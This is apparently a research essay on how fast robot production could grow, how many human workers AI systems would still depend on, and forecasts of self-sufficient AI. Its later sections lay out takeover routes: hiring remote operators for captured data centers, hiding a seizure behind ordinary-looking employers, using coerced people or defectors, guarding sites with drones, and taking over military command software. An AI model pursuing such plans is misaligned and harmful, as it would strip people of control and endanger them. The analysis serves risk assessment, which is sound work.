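Remote control could weaken human leverage before robots can work alone. An AI system could hire people anywhere in the world to operate robots inside a captured data center without having to pass a police line. To stop repairs, people would then have to cut the site's network connections as well as keep technicians out. Cutting the connections would stop the remote operators but not robots whose control models run on site. π0.7 has only about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so a data center could run it on a very small part of its hardware.

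## How fast robot numbers could grow

Robots that could do any repair would hardly weaken human control if only a few thousand existed. Manufacturers will probably ship 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids in 2026. If robots became able to do most manual work, factories could probably raise output to 1.5 to 3 million a year within about three years. Reaching 100 million a year might take another two to nine years, depending mainly on whether robots can build robot factories.

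### Production so far

Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
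| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it starts from a tiny base, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Demand for research and marketing robots is also a poor guide to how many a factory or mine would buy. Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped trend more reliable because customers already use these robots for inspection and security.

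The humanoid trend continued in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports shipments of about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of just over six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

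Counts for 2025 differ too. The research firm Omdia estimated 13,000, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites 14,400 from Chinese makers, about 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. On either count, growth has been faster than some analysts expected. TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) forecast in April that Chinese output would roughly double at most over the year.

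It is less clear that the robots are doing more useful work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the collection of training data still accounted for over 60% of shipments, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. On those figures, only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. TechNode, however, reports that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70%. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots hired out for entertainment, such as dancing.

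Market analysts expect growth to slow. The forecast TechNode reports has humanoid shipments rising from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, doubling about every 16 months. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) also forecasts slightly more than 500,000 in 2030. If output grew by the same percentage each year between TechNode's two figures and no robots wore out, the world would have a little over a million humanoids by the end of 2030.

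Demand for robotic arms may be growing faster as well. US and Canadian manufacturers ordered 10,989 industrial robots in the third quarter of 2026, about 25% more than a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026). Orders from makers of semiconductors, electronics and photonics nearly doubled. These arms could automate parts of the chip supply chain without humanoid robots. However, one quarter of data from one region is weak evidence of a new trend.

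### Growth under sudden demand

If robots became able to do most manual jobs, demand for them would jump. Denain and Rivière looked at past cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand rose.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
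| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. After a similar shock, the doubling time would be 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. For humanoids, they assume that growth first slows and the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime growth would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

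A machine that could replace most manual workers might be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors might push harder to expand production than wartime governments did. But companies can't order car factories to switch products, as those governments could when they needed tanks. Money also can't remove every delay. Even during a world war, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

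### Factories and reducers

A robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes more than two years, although an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed on RoboFab, a US humanoid factory that aims to make 10,000 robots a year in 70,000 square feet. They assume it will reach 60% of that target. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant.

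They estimate that building those factories would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. An AI system could not assemble a workforce that size in secret. Until robots can do these jobs, the workers could also stop production by leaving.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Epoch AI's reference humanoid has six planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers of this quality a year, so production cannot exceed

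3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 or 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Even that would require every other industry to give up its supply. If reducers became plentiful, torque sensors and the encoders that measure joint positions would limit output to about 1.25 million humanoids, and servo motors to about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are already common enough not to limit production.

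Better hands could lower these limits because they need more parts. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, each humanoid might need three times as many reducers. Suppliers of such hands are still small. AgiLink, a spin-off of AgiBot, has made just over 15,000 hands in total, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. That is enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots, while AgiBot alone had built 20,000 robots by September.

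Reducers are therefore a physical chokepoint for robot production, but a much weaker one than the EUV machines that chipmakers need. Factories can make reducers without a cleanroom, to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Many suppliers and robot makers are in Chinese industrial clusters, so a government trying to cut off the supply of reducers would probably need China's help.

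Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière judge 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These estimates are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. All assume that demand surges at the end of 2027. That date looks early, since today's robots fail at many unfamiliar tasks. A later surge would delay these production levels.

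### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the effect of robots that help make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine that effect in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note that describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robot factories. In the third, nanotechnology lets tiny machines build things much faster than large ones.

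During the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and that better-run organisations could triple output. Office workers who moved into manual jobs might double output again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10.

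That is probably too high for a quick gain, because twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials. Binder estimates a much smaller gain in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). With the same inputs, a US manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 50% more than the average plant. He attributes only a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management, which leaves a gain of around 17%. A gain of any size at this stage would still leave an AI system dependent on workers, who could refuse to follow its directions.

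For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the first doubling of robot numbers would take, assuming AI systems can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. US manufacturers use about $2.10 of buildings and equipment to add $1 of value a year. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce equipment worth as much as their own. Skilled AI management might make factories two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

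Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on their other method, which estimates how soon a robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, so the doubling time rises to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back down to about one year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

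Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles, based on cost trends in other industries. They think robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks, but they base this on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, so it is weak evidence about the coming decades.

### How a growth rate comes out

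In his August 2026 article, Binder replaces these rough ratios with detailed data on US industry. The government's input-output tables, the latest of which are for 2017, record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and related tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Binder combines both sets of tables with a model by the mathematician John von Neumann, which gives the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

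In an economy where robots make robots, this rate is limited even if labour is free, as Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, explains. Every product takes other products to make, so no industry can keep growing faster than its suppliers. For each product, the calculation requires that

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment.

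An invented economy with two industries shows how this fixes a growth rate. Workshops make machines, steelworks make steel, and neither needs people.

- Each machine in a workshop makes 2 new machines a year.
- Each new machine takes 10 tonnes of steel.
- Each machine in a steelworks makes 30 tonnes of steel a year.
- One machine in five wears out each year.

Suppose a share *s* of the machines is in workshops. Each of those uses 2 × 10 = 20 tonnes of steel a year, so supply matches demand when

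20 × *s* = 30 × (1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.6.

Of 100 machines, 60 therefore make 120 new ones a year, using the 1,200 tonnes of steel that the other 40 produce. Twenty machines wear out, so at the end of the year the economy has

100 + 120 − 20 = 200 machines.

It doubles every year. Workshops would run short of steel if they had more of the machines, and some steel would go unused if they had fewer. Binder's calculation finds the best mix and the growth rate for hundreds of industries at once.

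A real economy would not start with the best mix. Suppose only 10 of the 100 machines are in workshops, and machines cannot move between the two industries. The economy then puts all its new machines into workshops for two years, until the mix is about right.

| End of year | In workshops | In steelworks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| 2 | 78 | 58 | 136 |
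| 3 | 159 | 106 | 266 |
| 4 | 319 | 212 | 531 |

In the first year, the few workshops only replace machines that wear out. The total passes 200 about halfway through the third year and then doubles every year.

### Binder's results

Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods and no human labour. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses a slightly different set of 398 industries, shows how this result changes as the assumptions become more realistic. In this table, plants run day and night except for normal maintenance, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

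| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and AI needs computing hardware | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months to enter use | 14 months |
| People consume a large share of output | 26 months |

Robot factories would make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Construction's share would grow from about 5% to nearly 20%, and machinery's from 1% to 17%. Binder's article therefore claims that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In the series, however, a tenfold rise at today's plant hours lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

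Building time matters more as growth speeds up, because each factory ties up resources that could have been multiplying elsewhere. In a simple economy with one industry,

growth rate = rate without delays × e^(−growth rate × delay).

Binder counts the delay from building a factory as about half the construction time, since builders use materials gradually. An economy that would double every 10 months without delays would double every 12 months if factories took six months to build, and every 17 months if they took two years. Faster construction in China would therefore be a lasting advantage, though not an overwhelming one.

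Binder's calculation uses American methods, but he found similar growth rates in most of the 18 wealthy countries he checked. The third part of the series estimates that doubling times could fall to between four and eight months if companies redesigned production around robots, for instance by leaving out offices and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. This estimate is much more speculative than the one-year result.

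### Starting from today's economy

Like the invented economy, the real one has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, with many making consumer goods and relatively few making machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to a faster-growing mix while keeping people's consumption at today's level. In the model, electricity generation is the slowest essential industry to expand, because it is already large and power plants require a lot of equipment. It doubles in about four years and again in another two.

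If plants run day and night, the number of robots in Binder's scenario grows from almost nothing to about 20 million in around four years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder notes that this roughly matches Epoch AI's more optimistic production estimates. But both projections start with robots that already work well, so their agreement is not evidence about when such robots will arrive. His timeline begins when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost, and he thinks current systems are not close to that.

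In one of his simpler models, which applies directly to a partial seizure, a fully automated group of factories reinvests everything it makes and also receives some outside investment. If that investment is 13% of US output each year, total output doubles in about five years. If it is only 0.1%, or roughly $30 billion a year (about the cost of one 1 GW data center), doubling still takes no more than about twelve years. A small automated economy could therefore become dangerous if people left it alone for a decade, but they would have years to notice it and could refuse to sell it the machines it needed at the start.

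### Objections to rapid growth

A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another version of the first part, suggested that chip production might be the real bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but said he had not studied the question in detail.

His own assumptions suggest that it deserves more attention. He assumes that a server with eight GPUs can do the thinking of about 30 people at a time, so 100 million robots would need

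100 million ÷ 30 × 8 = 27 million GPUs.

At 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt, the robots' GPUs would need about 53 GW of data centers, compared with about 30 GW for all the AI chips sold as of 2025. The estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain could be 100 times too high or too low, and small control models may be enough for routine work. But a new fab takes three to five years to build, so chip supply could well slow the first few doublings in robot numbers. If so, people who cut off an AI system's chips would also limit how many robots it could direct.

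The economists Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth. In their model, automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, because the tasks people still do limit overall growth. They call these results very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated. Binder instead assumes full automation from the start. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analysis shows explosive growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, so Binder's figures are much more useful for judging how much time people would have after robots could replace them than for predicting when that will happen.

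### From 2 million to 100 million robots a year

Two million humanoids a year is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable three years after demand surges. One hundred million a year would be slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes. Growing from two million to 100 million is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at each growth rate, if parts and factory space kept up.

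| Source and assumption | Doubling time | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, humanoid trend since 2022 | 6 months | 2.8 |
| Denain and Rivière, wartime growth of mature robot types | 10–16 months | 4.7–7.5 |
| TechNode, forecast growth for 2026–2030 | 16 months | 7.4 |
| Forethought, growth that speeds up as costs fall | 1 year at first | 2.0–5.3 |
| Binder, all output reinvested | 1 year | 5.6 |
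| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 9.4 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, redesigned production | 4–8 months | 1.9–3.8 |

The shortest times are the least believable, because the six-month trend comes from a tiny industry and redesigned production would depend on many changes that no company has tried in combination. About five to nine years seems more reasonable. At RoboFab's density, manufacturers would need about 200 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant.

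Lee's estimate looks much slower, but it starts from a prototype and counts all the robots in use instead of yearly production. In his debate with Cotra, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair. Cotra asked him to imagine production doubling each year, from 1,000 robots to 2,000 and then 4,000. At that pace, manufacturers would need about 17 years to make 100 million robots in total and 20 to make a billion, so even yearly doubling falls within Lee's range.

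If production started at 2 million a year, the same yearly doubling would take about 6 years to reach 100 million robots and 9 to reach a billion. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on how many suitable factories exist when robots become capable. If better software is enough to make them capable, companies could build much of the production capacity beforehand, but if robots need new hands, production of the right parts might start close to zero.

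Lee agrees that growth in manufacturing is fairly predictable once it has begun, but he doubts that gains in reliability are. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, he says, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Brooks adds that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread because customers are slow to change how they work. That is a good reason to expect human-run companies to adopt robots slowly, but it would matter less in factories that an AI system already controlled, since the AI would not have to persuade customers.

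Wear would still matter. If production doubled every year and each robot lasted three years, only about an eighth of all the robots ever made would be out of service. If each lasted six months, about 70% would be. If people cut off the supply of motors and reducers, an AI system with robots that lasted only six months could lose all of them within six months of using up any stockpiled parts.

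## How many people an AI system would still need

If everyone who supplies and maintains AI systems stopped work tomorrow, most of those systems would shut down within days or weeks. Cotra guesses that they now depend on tens of millions of people. Robots and automated factories will reduce that number. An AI system that needs ten million people depends on broad public cooperation, but if it needed only a few thousand, it could hire them. People could also lose control while the number is still high, if enough of them kept working for pay, out of fear, or because they did not know who they were working for.

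### Self-sufficiency and the milestones around it

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep multiplying after every human had died. Cotra suggests that they might get their first extra copies by shrinking themselves or writing more efficient code. Once those savings ran out, they would have to build more hardware. They would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

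Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI has become self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work, a few people would still do odd tasks, and it would be unclear how hard those people would be to replace.

A later article in Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones for any industry. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce anything at all without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. The figures in this table are invented.

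| Stage | Output with both | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

The two losses need not add up to 100%. Farming would lose well over 90% of its output without its machines, but it has not reached adequacy because it would lose all of its output without people. Chess has reached supremacy because a human partner can only slow a chess program down.

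Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, the companies that equip them, power plants and everything else that AI systems run on. Production adequacy is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency, because an AI population can last only if it makes chips at least as fast as it loses them. That rate is surprisingly low. The AI chips sold as of 2025 amount to roughly 15 million GPUs, at 500,000 per gigawatt. If 3.3% failed each year, replacing them would take

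15 million × 0.033 = 500,000 GPUs a year,

or about 25,000 wafers. TSMC's four largest fabs can process more than 500 times as many. Output could therefore fall by over 99% when the people left and the AI population would still not shrink for lack of chips. But making even a few chips requires nearly every step of the supply chain to work, so the difficult part is getting from nothing to a little.

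### Forecasts ten and fifty years out

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a later article, she expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years and would not be totally shocked if it already had. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and AI companies would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Supremacy could take only one more year, which would be about 2031, counting from 2026.

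She thinks the AI systems of that time would learn physical skills from far less data than today's need. Reaching the production milestones would then depend mainly on putting AI to work in enough places and building enough robots. Mogensen and Stockton report much the same timing in *Beyond benchmarks*, based on an interview with her. By the early 2030s, AI would outperform the best experts at anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and automation of the physical world could come a year or two later.

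A year or two looks too short, because Cotra accepts that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. Denain and Rivière expect factories to take about three years after a surge in demand to reach even 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If good enough control software arrived in 2031, the robots would more likely follow in the mid-2030s, unless companies had already built the factories. That would still be roughly within Cotra's ten years.

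Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. His main evidence is that robots and self-driving cars have taken longer to spread than people expected, even when the technology worked. He also suspects that a body able to work for hours and heal its own cuts may need materials nobody knows how to make. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, he says, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a bird.

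Cotra thinks a superintelligent system might avoid that problem by directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could make it self-sufficient without millions of humanoid robots. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so this possibility justifies wide uncertainty about the date but gives little support to an early one.

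Both forecasts predate a METR report estimating that Anthropic's AI progress had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project responded by moving his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Not everyone moved so far; Ege Erdil, who debated Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo in November, gives 2040 as his median for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

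| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |

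The METR estimate is a good reason to expect Cotra's early steps sooner, because they are about research. It matters much less for Lee's forecast, because he already accepted that AI might have the necessary intelligence within ten years but still lack the bodies.

The last row is about a different event. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave the estimate in an interview published in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). An AI system could overthrow a government while it still needed people to run the power stations. If both he and Cotra are about right, people could lose political control several years before AI could survive without them.

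### Counting the people

Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess, and she would like someone to do a proper count. The companies closest to AI employ far fewer people. At 900 staff per gigawatt, data centers for all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would employ about 27,000. TSMC employs about 81,000, and the five largest makers of chip equipment employ somewhat over 100,000. That totals fewer than 250,000 people, even counting all of them as working only on AI.

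Nearly everyone in Cotra's figure must therefore work further away, in mines, chemical plants, power companies, shipping and the businesses that supply those. How many of them to count depends partly on definition. A copper mine, for example, serves the whole economy, and an AI system might need only a small part of its output. The industries that AI uses probably now employ far more people than it would need if it had to economise.

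Automation reduces the second number in a way that is easy to calculate, at least on average:

people needed = people needed today × share of work still done by people × growth in output.

Suppose today's output requires 20 million people and machines take over 19 of every 20 tasks. One million people could then maintain that output, or the original 20 million could support up to twenty times as much. An AI system would need far fewer people to keep running than to grow quickly, so people would have more power over its growth than over its survival.

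Lee objects that averages don't show where the work is, and that the number of people needed depends on how many places the work is in as well as how much of it there is. Each remote mine needs someone on site for whatever its robots can't do. Someone also has to climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and crawl through spaces under buildings to connect them.

Suppose the supply chain has 10,000 sites that each need human help. This figure is hypothetical but not unreasonably high, since the United States alone has more power plants than that. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 4.2 employees (168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per employee).

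| Arrangement at 10,000 sites | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| One person always on duty | 10,000 × 4.2 | 42,000 |
| Five people always on duty | 10,000 × 5 × 4.2 | 210,000 |
| A crew of five that visits 20 sites a month | 10,000 ÷ 20 × 5 | 2,500 |

The headcount in the last row is much smaller because the crew travels between sites. That many people would be enough if each site could wait up to a month for a repair, which might be true of a warehouse with spare robots but not of a chemical plant. The headcount therefore depends heavily on how long a site can stay broken, and an AI system could lower it by installing duplicate machines, as operators already do with network links. The need for specialized skills could raise it, because if the five people at a site must include an electrician and a specialist in one kind of pump, a crew from somewhere else may lack the skills to do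 the work.

When Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots, Lee disagreed. His first estimate was tens of millions, but he then said he did not know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. The table suggests that his argument about places fairly easily supports a figure in the hundreds of thousands. Tens of millions would require far more sites or a large crew at each one, which is hard to reconcile with machines doing 99% of the work.

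None of these figures includes the people who look after the workers. A repair crew needs food, housing and doctors. As long as society keeps functioning, the AI system doesn't have to provide these. If it had wrecked that society, it would also have to keep farms, water supplies and clinics running, so it would need more people.

### If everyone died

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI system that did this today would probably destroy itself too. It argued that without people to maintain its supplies, the system would lose electricity first, and its GPUs would wear out after five to seven years. Based on failure rates measured since then, the GPUs would probably last longer.

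The argument applies to AI systems with long-term goals, which need to survive to pursue them. Such a system might believe it could work out how to run everything by itself, but if it acted on that belief, its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. Capable robot hands would not be enough, since most people have excellent hands and cannot make chips. The system could practise first, but people would notice an AI learning to run a fab or a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its intentions.

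This last point has become weaker because Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC are all trying to get AI to run more of their factories, and Meta is testing repair robots. If its owners were paying for it to practise these tasks, an AI system with hidden aims would not have to practise them in secret.

Another reply is that the AI system could start very small. In this scenario, everyone else is gone, and one system about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on a chip with its own solar panels and controls two robots remotely. Each chip the robots salvage, with panels to power it, can run another copy of the system, and they can build more robots from scrap for it to control. The system does not need the grid. Home solar systems often switch off when the grid fails, but a good electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and wire.

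This takes little equipment. A GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads. If solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output, supplying that takes 8 kilowatts of panels, or about 20 rooftop panels. Over a 14-hour night, the GPU would use 28 kilowatt-hours, roughly half the capacity of an electric car's battery. One GPU could do the thinking of about four people, by Binder's very uncertain estimate.

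The robots are the weak point. Suppose each one can build one more a year. If none wore out, two robots would become about 1,000 in nine years and a million in 19. But if the robots lasted less than a year on average, they would wear out faster than they could multiply, and the project would end when the last one broke. If there were only two at the start, one flood or a pair of jammed arms could end the project.

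Today's robots are nowhere near good enough. They still struggle with jobs such as plugging in a network cable, and rebuilding another robot from scrap is far harder, so AI Impacts is right about the present. But the reply shows that AI Impacts' argument would fail long before anyone had automated the whole economy. Robots that could reliably repair and copy one another might be enough, given intact buildings, millions of abandoned chips and a couple of decades without interference.

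A system that valued its future would still have good reason to wait, since waiting is safer than starting again from two robots. That makes extinction somewhat less worrying, but it gives the system no reason to leave people in charge in the meantime. The system could take power away from people while still needing a great many of them alive and working.

### Refusing together

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. In a takeover as Christiano (2026) defines it in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be about as effective as one person trying to stop the US military. This definition allows for AI systems that still rely on people, and many human rulers have had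 such power while depending completely on farmers and soldiers.

Dependence gives workers power only if enough of them refuse at the same time. How many is enough depends on how many others could do the job:

share who must refuse > 1 − (people needed ÷ people able to do the work).

Suppose a million people have the relevant skills. If an AI system needs 800,000 of them, it will have too few once more than 20% refuse. If it needs only 10,000, more than 99% would have to refuse before it ran short. An automated supply chain may need only a few of these people, and AI Impacts points out that winning over a chosen few would be much easier than winning over everyone with the relevant skills.

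AI can also enable more people to do the work. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. A worker who takes directions through an earpiece needs less training. If that raised the number of possible recruits from one million to ten million, more than 99.9% of them would have to refuse in order to deny the AI enough workers.

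An AI system could afford a small workforce, but not tens of millions of people. At $100,000 each, 10,000 people would cost $1 billion a year, about a tenth of what a 1 GW data center can earn. The sites on Epoch AI's list, which total 20.4 GW, might together earn around $220 billion a year, enough to pay about 2 million people at that salary. An AI system that had openly seized its data centers would presumably lose most of its customers, so it would do better to keep the seizure secret.

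Secrecy also makes recruitment easier. A technician who answers an advertisement from an ordinary-looking company may never learn that an AI system is behind it. Someone who does find out may stay because they need the pay and think that resigning alone would change nothing, since another applicant would take the job. Other people might work for the system willingly, because they think it would govern better than politicians or because it is helping their side in a conflict.

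Mass refusal to work or obey has sometimes defeated people who seized power. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Around 12 million workers went on strike, the city lost its electricity and transport, and many senior officials refused to take Kapp's orders. He fled after four days. The strikers had advantages that people facing an AI might lack. They could see who had taken power, the elected government had called on them to strike, and Kapp had nobody to replace them.

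The Dutch railway strike of 1944 went much worse. About 30,000 railway workers walked out in September to hinder the German occupiers. The Germans brought in several thousand staff of their own and kept their military trains running. They also blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The strike held until the liberation the following May, but about 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. In the terms used for supplies, the occupiers' replacement time was short, and the public suffered heavily for each month of holding time.

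An AI system with a partly automated supply chain would be in a position more like the German one. It might need 5% of the old workforce to keep its own sites running, and could let everything else stop. Whether people could hold out would then depend on how much they relied on the same AI for electricity, food deliveries and hospitals.

Cotra says it matters a great deal whether an AI system would need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number is in the thousands or lower, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. That could happen years before the number reached zero.

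### Guards, soldiers and drones

Police who can walk into a data center can switch it off, even if it has plenty of gas and spare parts. An AI system trying to keep a site against people's wishes would therefore need people or machines to guard it. A few dozen armed helpers might hold off the local police for a while, but to hold off an army the system would need a government's forces on its side or weapons of its own.

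Human soldiers can refuse orders, and sometimes a few refusals are enough to stop a coup. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. An AI system giving orders to soldiers would face the same risk, unless it could persuade them that the orders came from their lawful commanders.

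In Ukraine, machines can already do much of the fighting. Ukrainian lawmaker Roman Kostenko estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with aerial drones and ground robots, without sending in infantry. In July 2025 another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. Some drones can follow a target on their own over the last few hundred metres if they lose their radio link.

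But people operated those machines remotely, and most ground robots carried supplies or wounded soldiers. Armies were also still large. In January 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 people. Drones had changed soldiers' work much more than their numbers. These examples are more than a year old and the field is changing fast, so they probably understate what armies can do in late 2026.

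Using force may well be easier to automate than repair. A drone can hit a truck without hands, and neither the drone nor the truck has to work afterwards. Factories also make about a thousand times as many drones as humanoid robots, though most of the drones are for civilian use. An AI system might therefore be able to use machines to defend a data center long before it could use them to maintain one.

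Automation would also reduce the number of people who could refuse to fight. If each pilot flies one drone, an attack with 1,000 drones at once needs 1,000 willing pilots. If software flies the drones and each person supervises 100, the attack needs ten people. If nobody has to approve a strike, an AI system that gained control of the command software could attack without recruiting anyone.

Cotra expects that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country will rely on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried. She places that point well after the first self-sufficient AI. The danger could arrive earlier, because an AI system would only need to keep people away from its own sites for longer than they are willing to fight for those sites, not defeat every army.

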